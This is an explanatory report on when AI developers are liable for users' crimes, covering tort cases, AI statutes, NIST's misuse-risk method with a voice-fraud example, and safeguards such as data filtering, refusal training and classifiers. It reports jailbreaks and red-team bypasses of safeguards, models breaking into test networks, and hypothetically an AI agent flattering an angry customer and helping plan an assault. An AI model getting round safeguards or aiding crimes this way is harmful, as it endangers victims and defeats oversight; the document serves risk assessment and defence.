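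The third Restatement goes further, according to the law professors Goldberg and Zipursky, whose paper *Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort* (2009) is based on a 2005 draft. Under Section 19, conduct can be careless if it foreseeably "combines with or permits" someone else's misconduct. Section 34 limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful. Section 37 leaves the general duty of care in place whenever the defendant's conduct helped create the risk. Goldberg and Zipursky think these sections together make people liable for the result if they carelessly increase the risk of someone else's wrongdoing.

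Goldberg and Zipursky illustrate the change with a car that stalls on a railway line because of a manufacturing defect. In one version, a train driver has time to stop but deliberately hits the car. In another, a sinkhole swallows it. Under section 34, the manufacturer escapes liability both times because nobody could have foreseen the event, and the driver's malice has no importance of its own. They object that this ignores the difference between harming someone and giving another person the chance to do so.

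They also argue that it misdescribes what courts do. A federal appeals court dismissed a suit against a fertiliser manufacturer over a terrorist bombing. Courts have rejected claims that phone makers are liable for distracted drivers and that gun makers are liable for shootings, and in 2005 Congress gave gun makers statutory protection. When an owner leaves the keys in a car and a thief takes it and injures someone, about twice as many states bar claims against the owner as allow them. An opinion in a case before the Supreme Court of Iowa (2013) quotes a similar warning from the Restatement's drafters, who considered crime much less likely than carelessness.

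Goldberg and Zipursky are critics of the new rule and chose their cases to oppose it, but the cases are numerous and hard to explain away. They accept that courts hold companies liable for others' wrongdoing on narrower grounds, and three of these could matter for AI:

- **Continuing control.** Someone who lends a car to a person they know to be an unfit driver may be liable for the crash, but in most states someone who sells or gives away the car is not. A developer that runs a model on its own computers resembles the lender. The developer of an open-weight model resembles the seller, so this doctrine might protect it even though it can never recall the model.
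- **Encouragement.** A California radio station offered prizes to the first listeners to find its travelling presenter, and two teenagers racing to get there caused a fatal crash. The court held that the station could be liable. A victim could make a similar argument about an AI agent that flatters an angry customer and helps plan an assault.
- **An independent defect.** If a product is dangerous even when everyone behaves well, another person's misconduct does not necessarily excuse its maker. An agent that sends private data to the wrong people by mistake is defective whether or not a criminal ever exploits it.

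### The English rule on intervening acts

English lawyers use the term *novus actus interveniens* ("new intervening act") for an act that ends the first party's responsibility. In *Weld-Blundell v Stephens* (1920), an accountant carelessly left a client's letter where someone could find it, and the client had to pay damages to the person the letter defamed. The client could not recover that money from the accountant. Lord Sumner, one of the judges, said that a careless person is not generally responsible for what a stranger "deliberately chooses to do".

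Later judges allowed more exceptions. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), young offenders escaped from an island camp while their guards slept, and damaged a yacht. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held that the government could owe the yacht's owner a duty of care. According to *Third Party Intervention in Tort*, Lord Reid denied that human action always breaks the chain between carelessness and harm. He required the later act to have been "something very likely to happen", but if it was, it did not matter whether the act was innocent or criminal.

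The Court of Appeal of England and Wales quoted this test in *Lamb v Camden LBC* (1981). A council's workers had broken a water main and made a house unfit to live in. Squatters then moved in and damaged it further, but the council did not have to pay for the squatters' damage. In 1987 the House of Lords also rejected a claim against the owners of an empty cinema that vandals had set on fire. There had been two small fires there before, but nobody had told the owners or the police, according to E-Law Resources' *Smith v Littlewoods Organisation Ltd*. The judges did not expect the owners to guard the building day and night.

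Lord Reid's test is difficult to apply to a product with millions of users. Somebody will very likely use a popular chatbot for fraud, but any particular user is very unlikely to use it to attack a hospital on a particular day. A victim's lawyer will describe the crime broadly and the company's lawyer will describe it narrowly, and the case may depend on which description the judge accepts.

If an AI agent causes harm without human direction, there may be no intervening person for a company to blame. OpenAI, for example, could not blame a human intruder for the Hugging Face break-in, but it could still argue that the attack was unforeseeable. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, point out that nobody can sue an AI system, because it is not a legal person, and that its independence makes it hard to prove what its makers foresaw or intended. They suggest that courts examine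 the system's goals, its ability to predict consequences and its safety design as indirect evidence of what its makers intended, what they foresaw and how much care they took.

### A named victim and an unknown client

Two American cases illustrate different ways of foreseeing a crime. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California*, decided by the Supreme Court of California in 1976, the foreseeable crime involved a specific offender and a specific victim. According to the complaint, Prosenjit Poddar told his therapist at a university hospital in August 1969 that he intended to kill a young woman when she returned from Brazil. He did not name her, but the therapist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist asked the campus police to detain Poddar, and they held him briefly but released him because he seemed rational. The therapist's superior then ordered no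 further action and told staff to destroy the therapist's notes. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her in October.

The court held that a therapist who concludes, or by professional standards should conclude, that a patient is seriously dangerous must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. The duty came from the relationship between therapist and patient. The police had no such relationship with Poddar and owed Tarasoff no duty, even though they had held him in custody.

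The American Psychiatric Association objected that therapists' predictions of violence are wrong more often than right, and that most of the errors are false alarms. The court replied that saving lives justified some unnecessary warnings. It also limited the duty by holding that a prediction that turns out wrong does not by itself prove negligence. The therapist in this case had allegedly predicted the killing, so the court did not have to decide how well he should have predicted it. The Los Angeles Times' *Doctor-Patient Secrecy Has Its Limits* reports that the parties settled out of court, so no jury ruled on the parents' claims.

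In *Remsburg*, the company knew almost nothing about the criminal. In July 1999 Liam Youens began buying information about Amy Boyer from Docusearch, an online investigation service. He paid $45 for her social security number and $109 for her place of work, which a subcontractor got by phoning Boyer under a false pretence. In October he drove to her workplace, shot her dead and killed himself. The police later found a website where he had written about stalking and killing her, but there was no evidence that anyone at Docusearch had seen it.

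The New Hampshire Supreme Court nevertheless held that an investigator has a duty to take reasonable care before selling a person's information to a client. It relied on general evidence that stalkers used investigators, that about 1.4 million Americans were stalked each year, and that identity thieves used social security numbers. It did not require Docusearch to foresee the exact crime. The court considered the duty especially clear when the investigator does not know who the client is or why they want the information. It decided only that Docusearch owed a duty and left the other parts of the claim undecided.

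The court did not ask what share of investigators' clients are stalkers. That share could be tiny even if stalking is common, because most clients may be landlords, lawyers or old friends. The ruling still makes sense, because asking a client a few questions takes little effort and the possible harm is death. But it would be much harder to justify a burdensome precaution on the same evidence.

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit applied the same state's law in *Jones v. Secord* (2012), but reached a different result. A man had killed someone with a stolen handgun, and the court found that the gun's owner had no duty to the victim because neither the particular risk nor its foreseeability was great enough. Docusearch, by contrast, had sold the killer what he asked for. A chatbot company also supplies what its users ask for and may learn of individual threats, so both *Tarasoff*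 and *Remsburg* are likely to matter in the suits against OpenAI over the shootings in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, and at Florida State University.

### How much precaution is enough?

The best-known formula for deciding whether someone took enough care comes from an accident. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while its attendant was away. The federal judge Learned Hand proposed comparing the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). A precaution is due when

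B < P × L.

Suppose a developer could spend $2 million a year on a safeguard that would remove a 0.5% annual chance of a $1 billion attack. The safeguard would prevent an expected loss of 0.005 × $1 billion = $5 million a year, which is more than it costs, so due care requires it. This holds as long as the annual chance of attack that it removes is above $2 million ÷ $1 billion, or 0.2%.

Nobody can estimate P accurately enough to tell whether the safeguard is required. It is required if the true chance of an attack is 0.5% a year, but not if it is 0.1%. The chance of seeing no attack in 20 years is 90% in the first case and 98% in the second, so two decades without an attack would hardly help to decide between them. No AI model stays in use for nearly that long, and attackers' abilities change every few months.

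Few safeguards remove a risk completely, so the formula should compare the cost with the reduction in expected loss. If P₀ is the probability without the safeguard and P₁ the probability with it, the test becomes

B < (P₀ − P₁) × L.

The table shows the yearly benefit of the $2 million safeguard if it removes all of the risk, and if it removes only 30% because most attackers find another way.

| Estimated chance of attack | Benefit if all risk disappears | Benefit if 30% disappears |
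|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1 million (not due) | $0.3 million (not due) |
| 0.5% | $5 million (due) | $1.5 million (not due) |
| 1% | $10 million (due) | $3 million (due) |

Experts who disagree about either figure can therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the developer was negligent. The estimate of L is also uncertain, though a tenfold error seems more likely for P.

The formula is more useful for cheap precautions. A $20,000 measure that removed the same risk would be required if P were above 0.002%, and a developer would struggle to argue that it was lower. Judges and juries rarely do this arithmetic. They usually ask what a reasonable company would have done, and often look at what the developer's competitors did. Leaving out a safeguard that every competitor uses is therefore risky, whatever its estimated benefit.

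The threat of a lawsuit may also be too weak to make a small company take the precaution. A developer worth $100 million cannot pay a $1 billion judgment. If it considers only its own money, its expected loss is 0.5% of $100 million, or $500,000, so the $2 million safeguard looks like a waste.

### Attempts to write the rule into AI law

Lawmakers could settle some of this uncertainty by stating when a developer answers for a user's crime. The New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), the June 2025 text of the RAISE Act, tried to do so for disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Harm inflicted by an "intervening human actor" would count as the result of a developer's activities only if three conditions held:

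- the developer's activities were a substantial factor in causing the harm
- the person's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of those activities
- the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm through a different design, security measures or safety protocols

The second condition is close to Lord Reid's test and could conflict with Hand's. Under Hand's test, the developer in the example above should buy the safeguard because a 0.5% chance of losing $1 billion is worth $5 million to avoid. But few people would call an outcome with a 0.5% chance probable. On that reading, a developer could ignore the rare and terrible crimes that the bill was about. A court might have avoided this by asking whether some serious misuse was probable, rather than whether this particular disaster was.

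The final law omits this clause. The governor signed the act on condition of amendments, and a text published by the New York State Senate repealed and replaced the June version. Gluck notes that the final law contains neither the "probable consequence" nor the "substantial factor" wording, and sees this as a broader standard. The definition of catastrophic risk is broader, but this does not make developers liable for users' crimes. The June text would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so counting harm from users' crimes could have affected whether a model could be released. The final law mainly requires developers to publish and follow a safety framework. Victims cannot sue under either version and would have to rely on negligence or other general law.

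Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, uses a test based on intent. It prohibits developing or deploying an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims" to incite or encourage people to harm themselves, harm others or commit crimes. A developer does not break this rule by foreseeing misuse and carelessly failing to prevent it, or by training a model to be agreeable, even if the model then encourages an angry customer. The act also protects a defendant when another person uses its system in a prohibited way, and only the state's attorney general can enforce it. An honest company can follow this test more easily than one that requires it to predict criminals' behaviour, but the test gives a careless company almost no reason to improve.

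The U.S. Senate's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development Act* (AI LEAD Act) goes furthest in the other direction. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the bill in 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and let victims sue developers in federal court. A developer would be liable for a defect that makes a system unreasonably dangerous when someone uses or misuses it "in a reasonably foreseeable manner", even if the developer had taken all possible care. The bill also covers financial losses, which would help fraud victims.

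The bill does not define foreseeable misuse, so the European dispute about whether the phrase includes crime could recur. The phrase probably includes some crimes, because the section on deployers refers to a person who "intentionally misuses" a system. The bill defines a deployer as anyone who uses a system, even for personal purposes, so a fraudster who used one would be a deployer and could be liable in the same way as a developer.

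Victims would still have to prove that the defect was a "proximate cause" of the harm, the American term for a cause close enough to justify liability. A developer could therefore argue that the criminal's choice was an intervening act. Developers of open-weight models would have another defence if the harm came solely from a substantial modification they had not authorised or reasonably anticipated. But people have removed the safeguards from many open models, so a developer would find it hard to say that it had not anticipated this.

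If a developer carelessly omitted a common safeguard, and this allowed a gang to use its model to break into a hospital's computers, the developer would not have broken the Texas rule. It might be liable under the AI LEAD Act, if the missing safeguard counted as a defect and the court accepted that the defect was a proximate cause of the harm.

### Does writing down a risk make a company liable for it?

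A company that assesses the risk of misuse creates a record of what it foresaw. In US civil cases, each side can usually demand relevant documents from the other, and a company's own statements are generally admissible against it. A sentence in an assessment such as "criminals could use this model to attack hospitals" may therefore help a victim prove that the harm was foreseeable. In the suit over the Hugging Face break-in, the Attorney General of California has drawn heavily on OpenAI's own account of its failures.

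A document that applies Hand's formula may be the most damaging evidence against a company. In a 1981 case about a 13-year-old boy burned in a Ford Pinto, a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating the victim. Ford knew from its crash tests that the fuel tank was vulnerable, and the court condemned the company for weighing the cost of repairs against people's lives. A developer that records a 0.1% chance of a $1 billion attack and declines a $2 million safeguard has followed the formula correctly, because the expected loss is only $1 million. But if the attack happens, jurors may see only that the company knew about the risk and did nothing.

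The older cases are mixed on whether ignorance protects a company. The cinema's owners benefited from not knowing about the earlier fires, and the therapist's correct prediction was central to the claim in *Tarasoff*. However, courts consider what a defendant should have foreseen as well as what it did foresee. Docusearch had no file on Youens, but this did not protect it, because the danger of stalkers was public knowledge. Misuse of AI for fraud and hacking is now at least as well known, so a developer gains little by leaving it out of an assessment. Silence protects a company mainly when only its own staff have noticed a new risk, which is also when other people most need to hear about it.

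A written assessment can also help the defence by showing that staff looked for the danger, considered several safeguards and had reasons for their choice. The *Tarasoff* court would not treat a reasonable judgement as negligent just because it turned out wrong. The company is in a much worse position if the assessment recommends a cheap safeguard that nobody installs.

Fear of lawsuits probably makes some assessments less candid, though this is hard to measure because companies do not disclose what they leave out. Staff may use vague language, avoid numbers or discuss the worst risks only with lawyers, whose advice usually stays confidential. The engineers who could reduce those risks may then never read about them.

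Lawmakers can reduce this fear by rewarding disclosure. The Texas act protects a company that discovers its own violation through testing, including red-teaming. Republican Senator Cynthia Lummis's bill, the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), would protect developers from lawsuits over errors their products make when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use them. In return, developers would have to publish each product's instructions, limitations and test methods. A developer could lose the protection if it found a serious new fault and caused harm by failing to update these documents within 30 days. The bill does not cover users' crimes, and extending it to them would be riskier because published details of a weakness could help attackers. Confidential reports to a regulator would avoid that problem, but victims should still be able to sue over safeguards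 that the company should have installed.

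## How can a developer identify likely misuse before release?

Before a developer can take reasonable precautions against crime, it has to work out which crimes its model could make easier. NIST set out a method for this in AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the draft guidance that drew many comments on its scope. NIST released the second draft on 15 January 2025 and accepted comments until 15 March, according to its *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. Five days after the release, President Trump revoked the executive order on which NIST had based the guidance. NIST does not appear to have published a final version, and Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* lists the status since March 2025 as "processing consultation". In November 2026 NIST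 requested comments on a separate draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the extra ability that people gain from using a system.

The second draft of AI 800-1 applies to general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well at seriously dangerous tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A model counts even if safeguards normally stop users from reaching those abilities. NIST limits the guidance to deliberate misuse and excludes accidental harm in a footnote. However, the appendix on chemical and biological risks suggests that organisations may also consider unintentional harm by researchers who lack safety expertise. A developer that follows the main text therefore needs a separate process for accidents.

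Suppose a developer is preparing a general-purpose model with a feature that can imitate anyone's voice from a short recording. People losing their voice to illness could use it to keep sounding like themselves, but fraudsters could use it to impersonate someone on the phone and ask that person's grandparents for money. This danger is much smaller than those NIST mainly had in mind, but the method is the same. The numbers in this example are invented.

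### Forecasts and threat profiles

The first step, practice 1.1, is to forecast what the model will be able to do. The developer looks at proxy models, which are models already in use with similar abilities, to find out how often people misuse them, how useful they are for harmful tasks and how well their safeguards work. Less similar models can also be informative, because if a weaker model already presents a risk, the developer should test the new one for it. The developer then judges how uncertain the forecast is. If the forecast can't rule out a dangerous ability, NIST recommends that the developer consider testing more often during development and planning stronger safeguards.

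For the voice feature, the proxies are voice-copying tools already on the market. Suppose the staff learn that fraudsters use these tools, but that the tools need a minute of clear speech and handle live conversation badly. The new model will probably need only 15 seconds of speech and will probably reply without a pause.

Practice 1.2 is to write threat profiles before training begins. Each profile identifies who might misuse the model, the chain of tasks they would have to complete, how the model's abilities would affect each task, and the harm that would follow. One ability may need several profiles, because a criminal gang and a state would use it differently. In the appendix on chemical and biological misuse, NIST describes attackers by their expertise, time, access to materials and skill at using AI models, including bypassing safeguards.

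In this profile, the attacker is a small gang with no technical training. Its members phone older people and pretend to be a grandchild who urgently needs money.

| Task | Does the model help? | Existing barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Find a target and a recording of the grandchild | No | Many people have no public recordings |
| Copy the grandchild's voice | A lot | Other tools need longer recordings |
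| Hold a live conversation | A lot | Other tools respond slowly |
| Persuade the target to pay | A little | Some people hang up and ring the grandchild |
| Collect the money | No | Banks question or delay unusual transfers |

### Estimating the added harm

Under Practice 1.3, staff estimate how likely the harm in each profile is and how bad it would be, using numbers where they can. They compare the model with the tools attackers already have to see whether it might let more people attempt the crime, make it cheaper or make it succeed more often. NIST also recommends considering how many attackers there are, what they want, and how well prepared their victims are.

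The expected loss here is the number of calls multiplied by the success rate and the average loss, which is €3,000.

| Tools available to fraudsters | Calls per year | Success rate | Successful frauds | Loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, so they imitate the voice themselves | 20,000 | 1% | 200 | €600,000 |
| Existing voice-copying tools | 24,000 | 1.5% | 360 | €1,080,000 |
| The new model, without safeguards | 30,000 | 2% | 600 | €1,800,000 |

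The marginal risk is the difference between the last two rows, €720,000 a year. Comparing the new model with no tool would give €1.2 million, but existing tools already make €480,000 of that harm possible. But if every developer measures its model against the previous one, each may find only a modest increase while total losses triple, as they do in this table.

The estimate also depends on tasks that the model doesn't help with. If the gangs have only enough bank accounts to collect from 450 victims a year, the new model adds 90 successful frauds worth €270,000, instead of 240 worth €720,000. Talking to a bank's fraud department might therefore improve the estimate more than another month of testing the voice. The staff keep the higher figure because gangs could probably recruit more people to receive the money.

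### Testing the model and its safeguards

Practice 2.1 is to match each dangerous ability with measures that would control it, and to explain why they should be enough. The developer weighs the costs and benefits of these measures and compares the risk with its own tolerance, which may reflect its legal duties. NIST does not set a tolerance. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) recommended adding risk thresholds. Suppose this developer decides before testing to accept no more than €200,000 a year in added fraud. Since the victims would bear that loss, they might reasonably prefer a lower limit.

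The planned safeguard is a consent check that requires a voice's owner to read a randomly chosen sentence aloud before the feature will copy their voice.

The staff then measure the model's abilities (practice 4.1). NIST suggests starting with cheap tests that could show that the model lacks a dangerous ability, and running more expensive ones if the results are worrying or unclear. If a model fails at something much easier than the crime, it will probably fail at the crime too, but success at the easier task proves little. Failure at one necessary step is also good evidence that the model could not carry out the whole crime alone, although the person using it may be able to do that step. Where the work does not divide neatly between person and model, NIST considers testing them together the only directly meaningful measure. Testers should also get the best performance they can from the model,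 for example by improving the prompts or training it further, because a criminal may do the same.

The staff cannot defraud real grandparents, so they recruit families who agree to receive a mixture of calls from real relatives and copied voices. Volunteers mistake the existing tool's copy for their relative in 30% of the calls that use it, and the new model's copy in 40%. That increase of a third matches the assumed rise in successful frauds from 1.5% to 2%. The absolute figures are less useful, because volunteers who expect fake calls are on their guard, unlike someone woken at midnight, and because a person can be fooled by a voice without sending money.

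The next step is to red-team the safeguards (practice 4.2). NIST recommends choosing testers with the right expertise and no reason to want the safeguard to pass. They should know at least as much about the system as an attacker could. If real attackers would have more time or money, the developer can compensate by giving the testers extra access or dividing the task into easier parts.

If the red team gets past the consent check in 10% of its attempts, a gang that can make ten attempts has about a 65% chance of getting through at least once, by the same calculation as for the refund agent. Reporting that the check is 90% effective could therefore mislead. Similarly, OpenAI reports that its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of jailbreaks for hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but this does not mean that 91.5% of attackers would fail.

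The table shows the added loss if the developer locks an account after a given number of failed attempts, assuming that each gang has one account and that gangs that fail go back to the existing tools.

| Attempts allowed | Chance that a gang gets through | Added loss per year | Added loss if the original estimate was half the true figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | €72,000 | €144,000 |
| 2 | 19% | €137,000 | €274,000 |
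| 10 | 65% | €469,000 | €938,000 |

The added loss is within the limit if the developer allows two attempts but more than twice the limit with ten, so the developer should not release the feature with ten attempts. NIST also suggests leaving a margin of safety, and a larger one where the risk is more severe or less certain. If the staff think the true harm could be double their estimate, they can allow only one attempt. Honest customers who stumble over the sentence would then lose access, including some of the people with failing voices who need the feature most.

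### Why the results are uncertain

One of the seven difficulties NIST acknowledges with assessments like this is that the models are general-purpose. The voice feature has an obvious criminal use, but the rest of the model might help with thousands of other crimes, some of them only after another company has built it into a product. A list of threat profiles includes only crimes that somebody has thought of, so NIST recommends using real cases and expert opinion to find the gaps, and adding profiles as research reveals new risks. This should work reasonably well for old crimes done in new ways, but less well for crimes without precedent.

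Tests can underestimate the risk because real attackers are difficult to imitate. A company may lack their time, equipment or specialist knowledge, and some realistic tests would be dangerous or unethical, such as making a volatile substance or intimate images of real people. Tests can also overestimate the risk, because professional testers may get past a check that would stop an amateur gang. But if someone skilled publishes the method, amateurs may be able to use it too. NIST recommends considering this possibility and how quickly the developer could respond.

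Test results may also fail to match what happens in real use. A model that does well at one task may do badly at another that looks similar, and a cheap test may suggest a danger that disappears under more realistic conditions. NIST recommends comparing test scores with what happened after the release of proxy models. For the voice feature, the developer would check whether tools that fooled more volunteers also led to more fraud. That data may be hard to get, because banks may not know which calls used a copied voice.

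The other four difficulties are:

- The model is only one element of the risk, as the shortage of bank accounts shows.
- Developers cannot reliably predict a model's dangerous abilities from its size, training data or computing power.
- Few people have the expertise to judge some risks, and governments keep part of the knowledge about weapons secret.
- Safeguards are often brittle, and few methods exist for testing whether they are adequate in real conditions.

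The lack of expertise is probably worst for small developers. NIST suggests that government agencies could supply threat profiles for chemical and biological weapons.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a broader review from Oxford and other institutions, covers safety risks from advanced AI in general. It sorts unresolved problems into three types: a lack of scientific or technical consensus, conflicts between AI practice and established risk management, and agreed practices that are not carried out properly. It finds open problems at every stage from planning to mitigation, including how to define a system's scope, set criteria for acceptable risk, identify sources of risk, gather information inside and outside the company, estimate severity and likelihood, and decide whether to release.

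Several of these problems correspond to weak points in the voice example. Better research could improve the €720,000 estimate, but it could not settle the €200,000 limit. That limit depends on how much harm to strangers is acceptable in return for the feature's benefits. Ziosi and colleagues identify who is best placed to work on each problem but deliberately propose no solutions. They also warn that a short list of problems in one area may only mean that researchers have not studied it enough.

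### How forecasts of hacking ability fared in 2026

NIST recommends that developers compare their past predictions with what happened. The UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* makes this possible for hacking by estimating models' time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, in human experts' time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had an estimated 80% chance of completing tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

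In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months. A horizon of 16 minutes would grow to 45 minutes after a year at the first rate and 94 minutes at the second. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then went well beyond both trends.

AISI had described its curve as a fit to past results, not a prediction, so this was not strictly a failed forecast. Still, a developer following practice 1.1 might well have extended the curve, and would have had some reason for confidence. When AISI tested whether the February figure depended on any single model, leaving one out moved the doubling time only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also noted that METR's results for software tasks implied a similar doubling time, 4.2 months. These checks were good evidence that the past trend was real, but they could not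 show that it would continue.

The tests could not measure exactly how far ahead the new models were. Only six of AISI's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI had also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the small units of text that a model processes) to compare models fairly. Without the limit, success rates were too high to calculate a time horizon. An attacker with enough money would not face this limit, and NIST wants developers to allow for such differences between testers and attackers.

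Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen tests, most of which measure the ability to turn a software flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. A developer that had scheduled its safeguards according to the trend would have had them ready about seven months too late for a model like Mythos Preview.

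Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had provided up to $100 million in credits for using the model to secure software, so at least part of the increase may reflect more searching. In curl, a heavily audited code library that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. To estimate the marginal risk, Epoch AI would have needed to know what earlier models could have found with the same budget.

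AISI then built harder tests, including Zero Energy, the better protected network that two OpenAI models have since broken into with their safeguards off. Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that the institute had expected the network to hold "for a lot longer". GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). A setup error gave the model a head start, and no security team was defending the network, so its success rate against a well-defended company could be lower.

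OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt at Zero Energy, so a developer that used it as a proxy for the new model would have had no successes to forecast from. Tests with several levels of difficulty give a little more warning. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra, the other model that broke into Zero Energy, on a set of hacking challenges.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
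|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The older model's scores showed some ability, but they did not show that success on the easy challenges would more than quadruple with the newer model. Both models also did better on the hard challenges than the medium ones, so the difficulty labels were a poor guide to what a model could do.

Testing the model itself is more reliable than forecasting, if the developer tests the version it will release. The version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested before the model's launch did not complete Cooling Tower, another of AISI's simulated networks. A newer version completed it in three of ten attempts, the first model to do so.

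## Which preventive measures can a developer take, and how well do they work?

When testing shows that a model could help with a serious crime, the developer can limit what the model learns, train it to refuse harmful requests, use other software to screen conversations, or restrict who may use the model. The developer also has to stop people from stealing the model, because a thief with a copy can avoid most of the other measures. Determined experts can get past all of these, so the useful comparison is how much effort a criminal needs to bypass each one and how many honest people it obstructs.

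### Removing dangerous material from training data

A language model gets most of its knowledge from the text it is trained on. If the developer removes documents about dangerous viruses before training, there should be little dangerous knowledge for anyone to extract later. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens of text.

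The researchers used software to flag documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious biological words. They removed every flagged document from the main training text, about 8% of the total. For the final phase of training, they also tried a milder filter, using a small AI classifier to check the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. This cut the share removed in that phase from 9.4% to 5.0%, and the classifier used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

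The filtered models did much worse on questions about weapons-related biology, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models further on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models protected only by methods applied after training. Such methods usually fail within several hundred steps.

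These results are promising, but the models were small. The researchers stopped training when the unfiltered model reached 50% on a four-option multiple-choice test, where guessing would score 25%. A much more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from ordinary biology. The test also used harmless questions as a proxy for weapons knowledge. 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the original training text, so a well-funded attacker could train for longer.

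The main weakness of filtering training data is that the model can still use dangerous information if someone supplies it, for example through a search tool. Filtering also makes the model less useful to honest scientists, because the developer cannot simply restore the missing knowledge for a vaccine researcher.

Some crimes rely on abilities that legitimate users also want, so the developer has no separate body of text to remove from the training data. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview to its general skill at programming and reasoning, which is what most customers pay for. The developer of a voice-copying feature has the same problem, since fraudsters and people losing their voices want the model to do the same thing.

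### Training a model to refuse

Developers also train models on examples of requests to decline. This needs no extra software when people use the model, and it can cover far more subjects than a list of banned words. But many requests look the same whether or not the sender is malicious. OpenAI partly addresses this in GPT-6 Astra, which it trained to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. Most customers then face fewer refusals, as long as the company flags the right people.

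The best evidence on how well safeguards hold up comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), whose staff try to defeat them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found that one model took experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak as another released six months earlier. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by an AISI researcher, Davies (2025) says the time needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours. AISI still found weaknesses in every system it tested.

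The progress was uneven. Davies reported that getting a model to help with biological misuse took about five hours, while getting other harmful content took 10 minutes, because companies had concentrated on a few severe risks. Jailbreaking the newest models took from about 30 minutes to five hours, depending on the company. More capable models were not reliably harder to jailbreak, as differences in capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. A company therefore can't expect the problem to disappear as its models improve.

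AISI measured whole systems, so these figures do not separate the protection that came from refusals from that of other safeguards. They also measure how long an expert needs, and an amateur with a published method may need much less. In a later test, AISI's experts found a single way around the safeguards that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI gave them, including longer tasks for agents, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

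Refusal training teaches a model to withhold dangerous knowledge but doesn't remove that knowledge. People may still extract it with the right wording, and anyone who can retrain the model can remove the refusal behaviour entirely.

### Classifiers that screen requests and answers

A classifier, in this setting, is a smaller AI system that monitors a conversation and blocks the main model's answer if the exchange looks dangerous. Anthropic has published the most detailed trials. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7% and led the system to refuse an extra 0.38% of 5,000 sampled conversations, or about 19.

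*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that needs much less computation. It starts with a probe, a simple calculation on numbers the main model already produces internally as it writes, so the probe adds almost no computation. When the probe's score is high, which happened for about 5.5% of traffic, a separate classifier reads the question and answer together. The system then combines the two scores to decide whether to block the answer.

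Anthropic offered bounties to anyone who could find a single approach that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers counted an approach as a serious weakness if it worked on more than five of the questions and produced at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts | Computing cost compared with the older system | Queries refused in ordinary use |
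|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older classifiers, reading questions and answers separately | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both together | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then a better one | 5 | 569,000 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The testers spent about 1,700 hours on the last system and needed 30 hours to find its one serious weakness. Nobody found an approach that worked on all eight questions.

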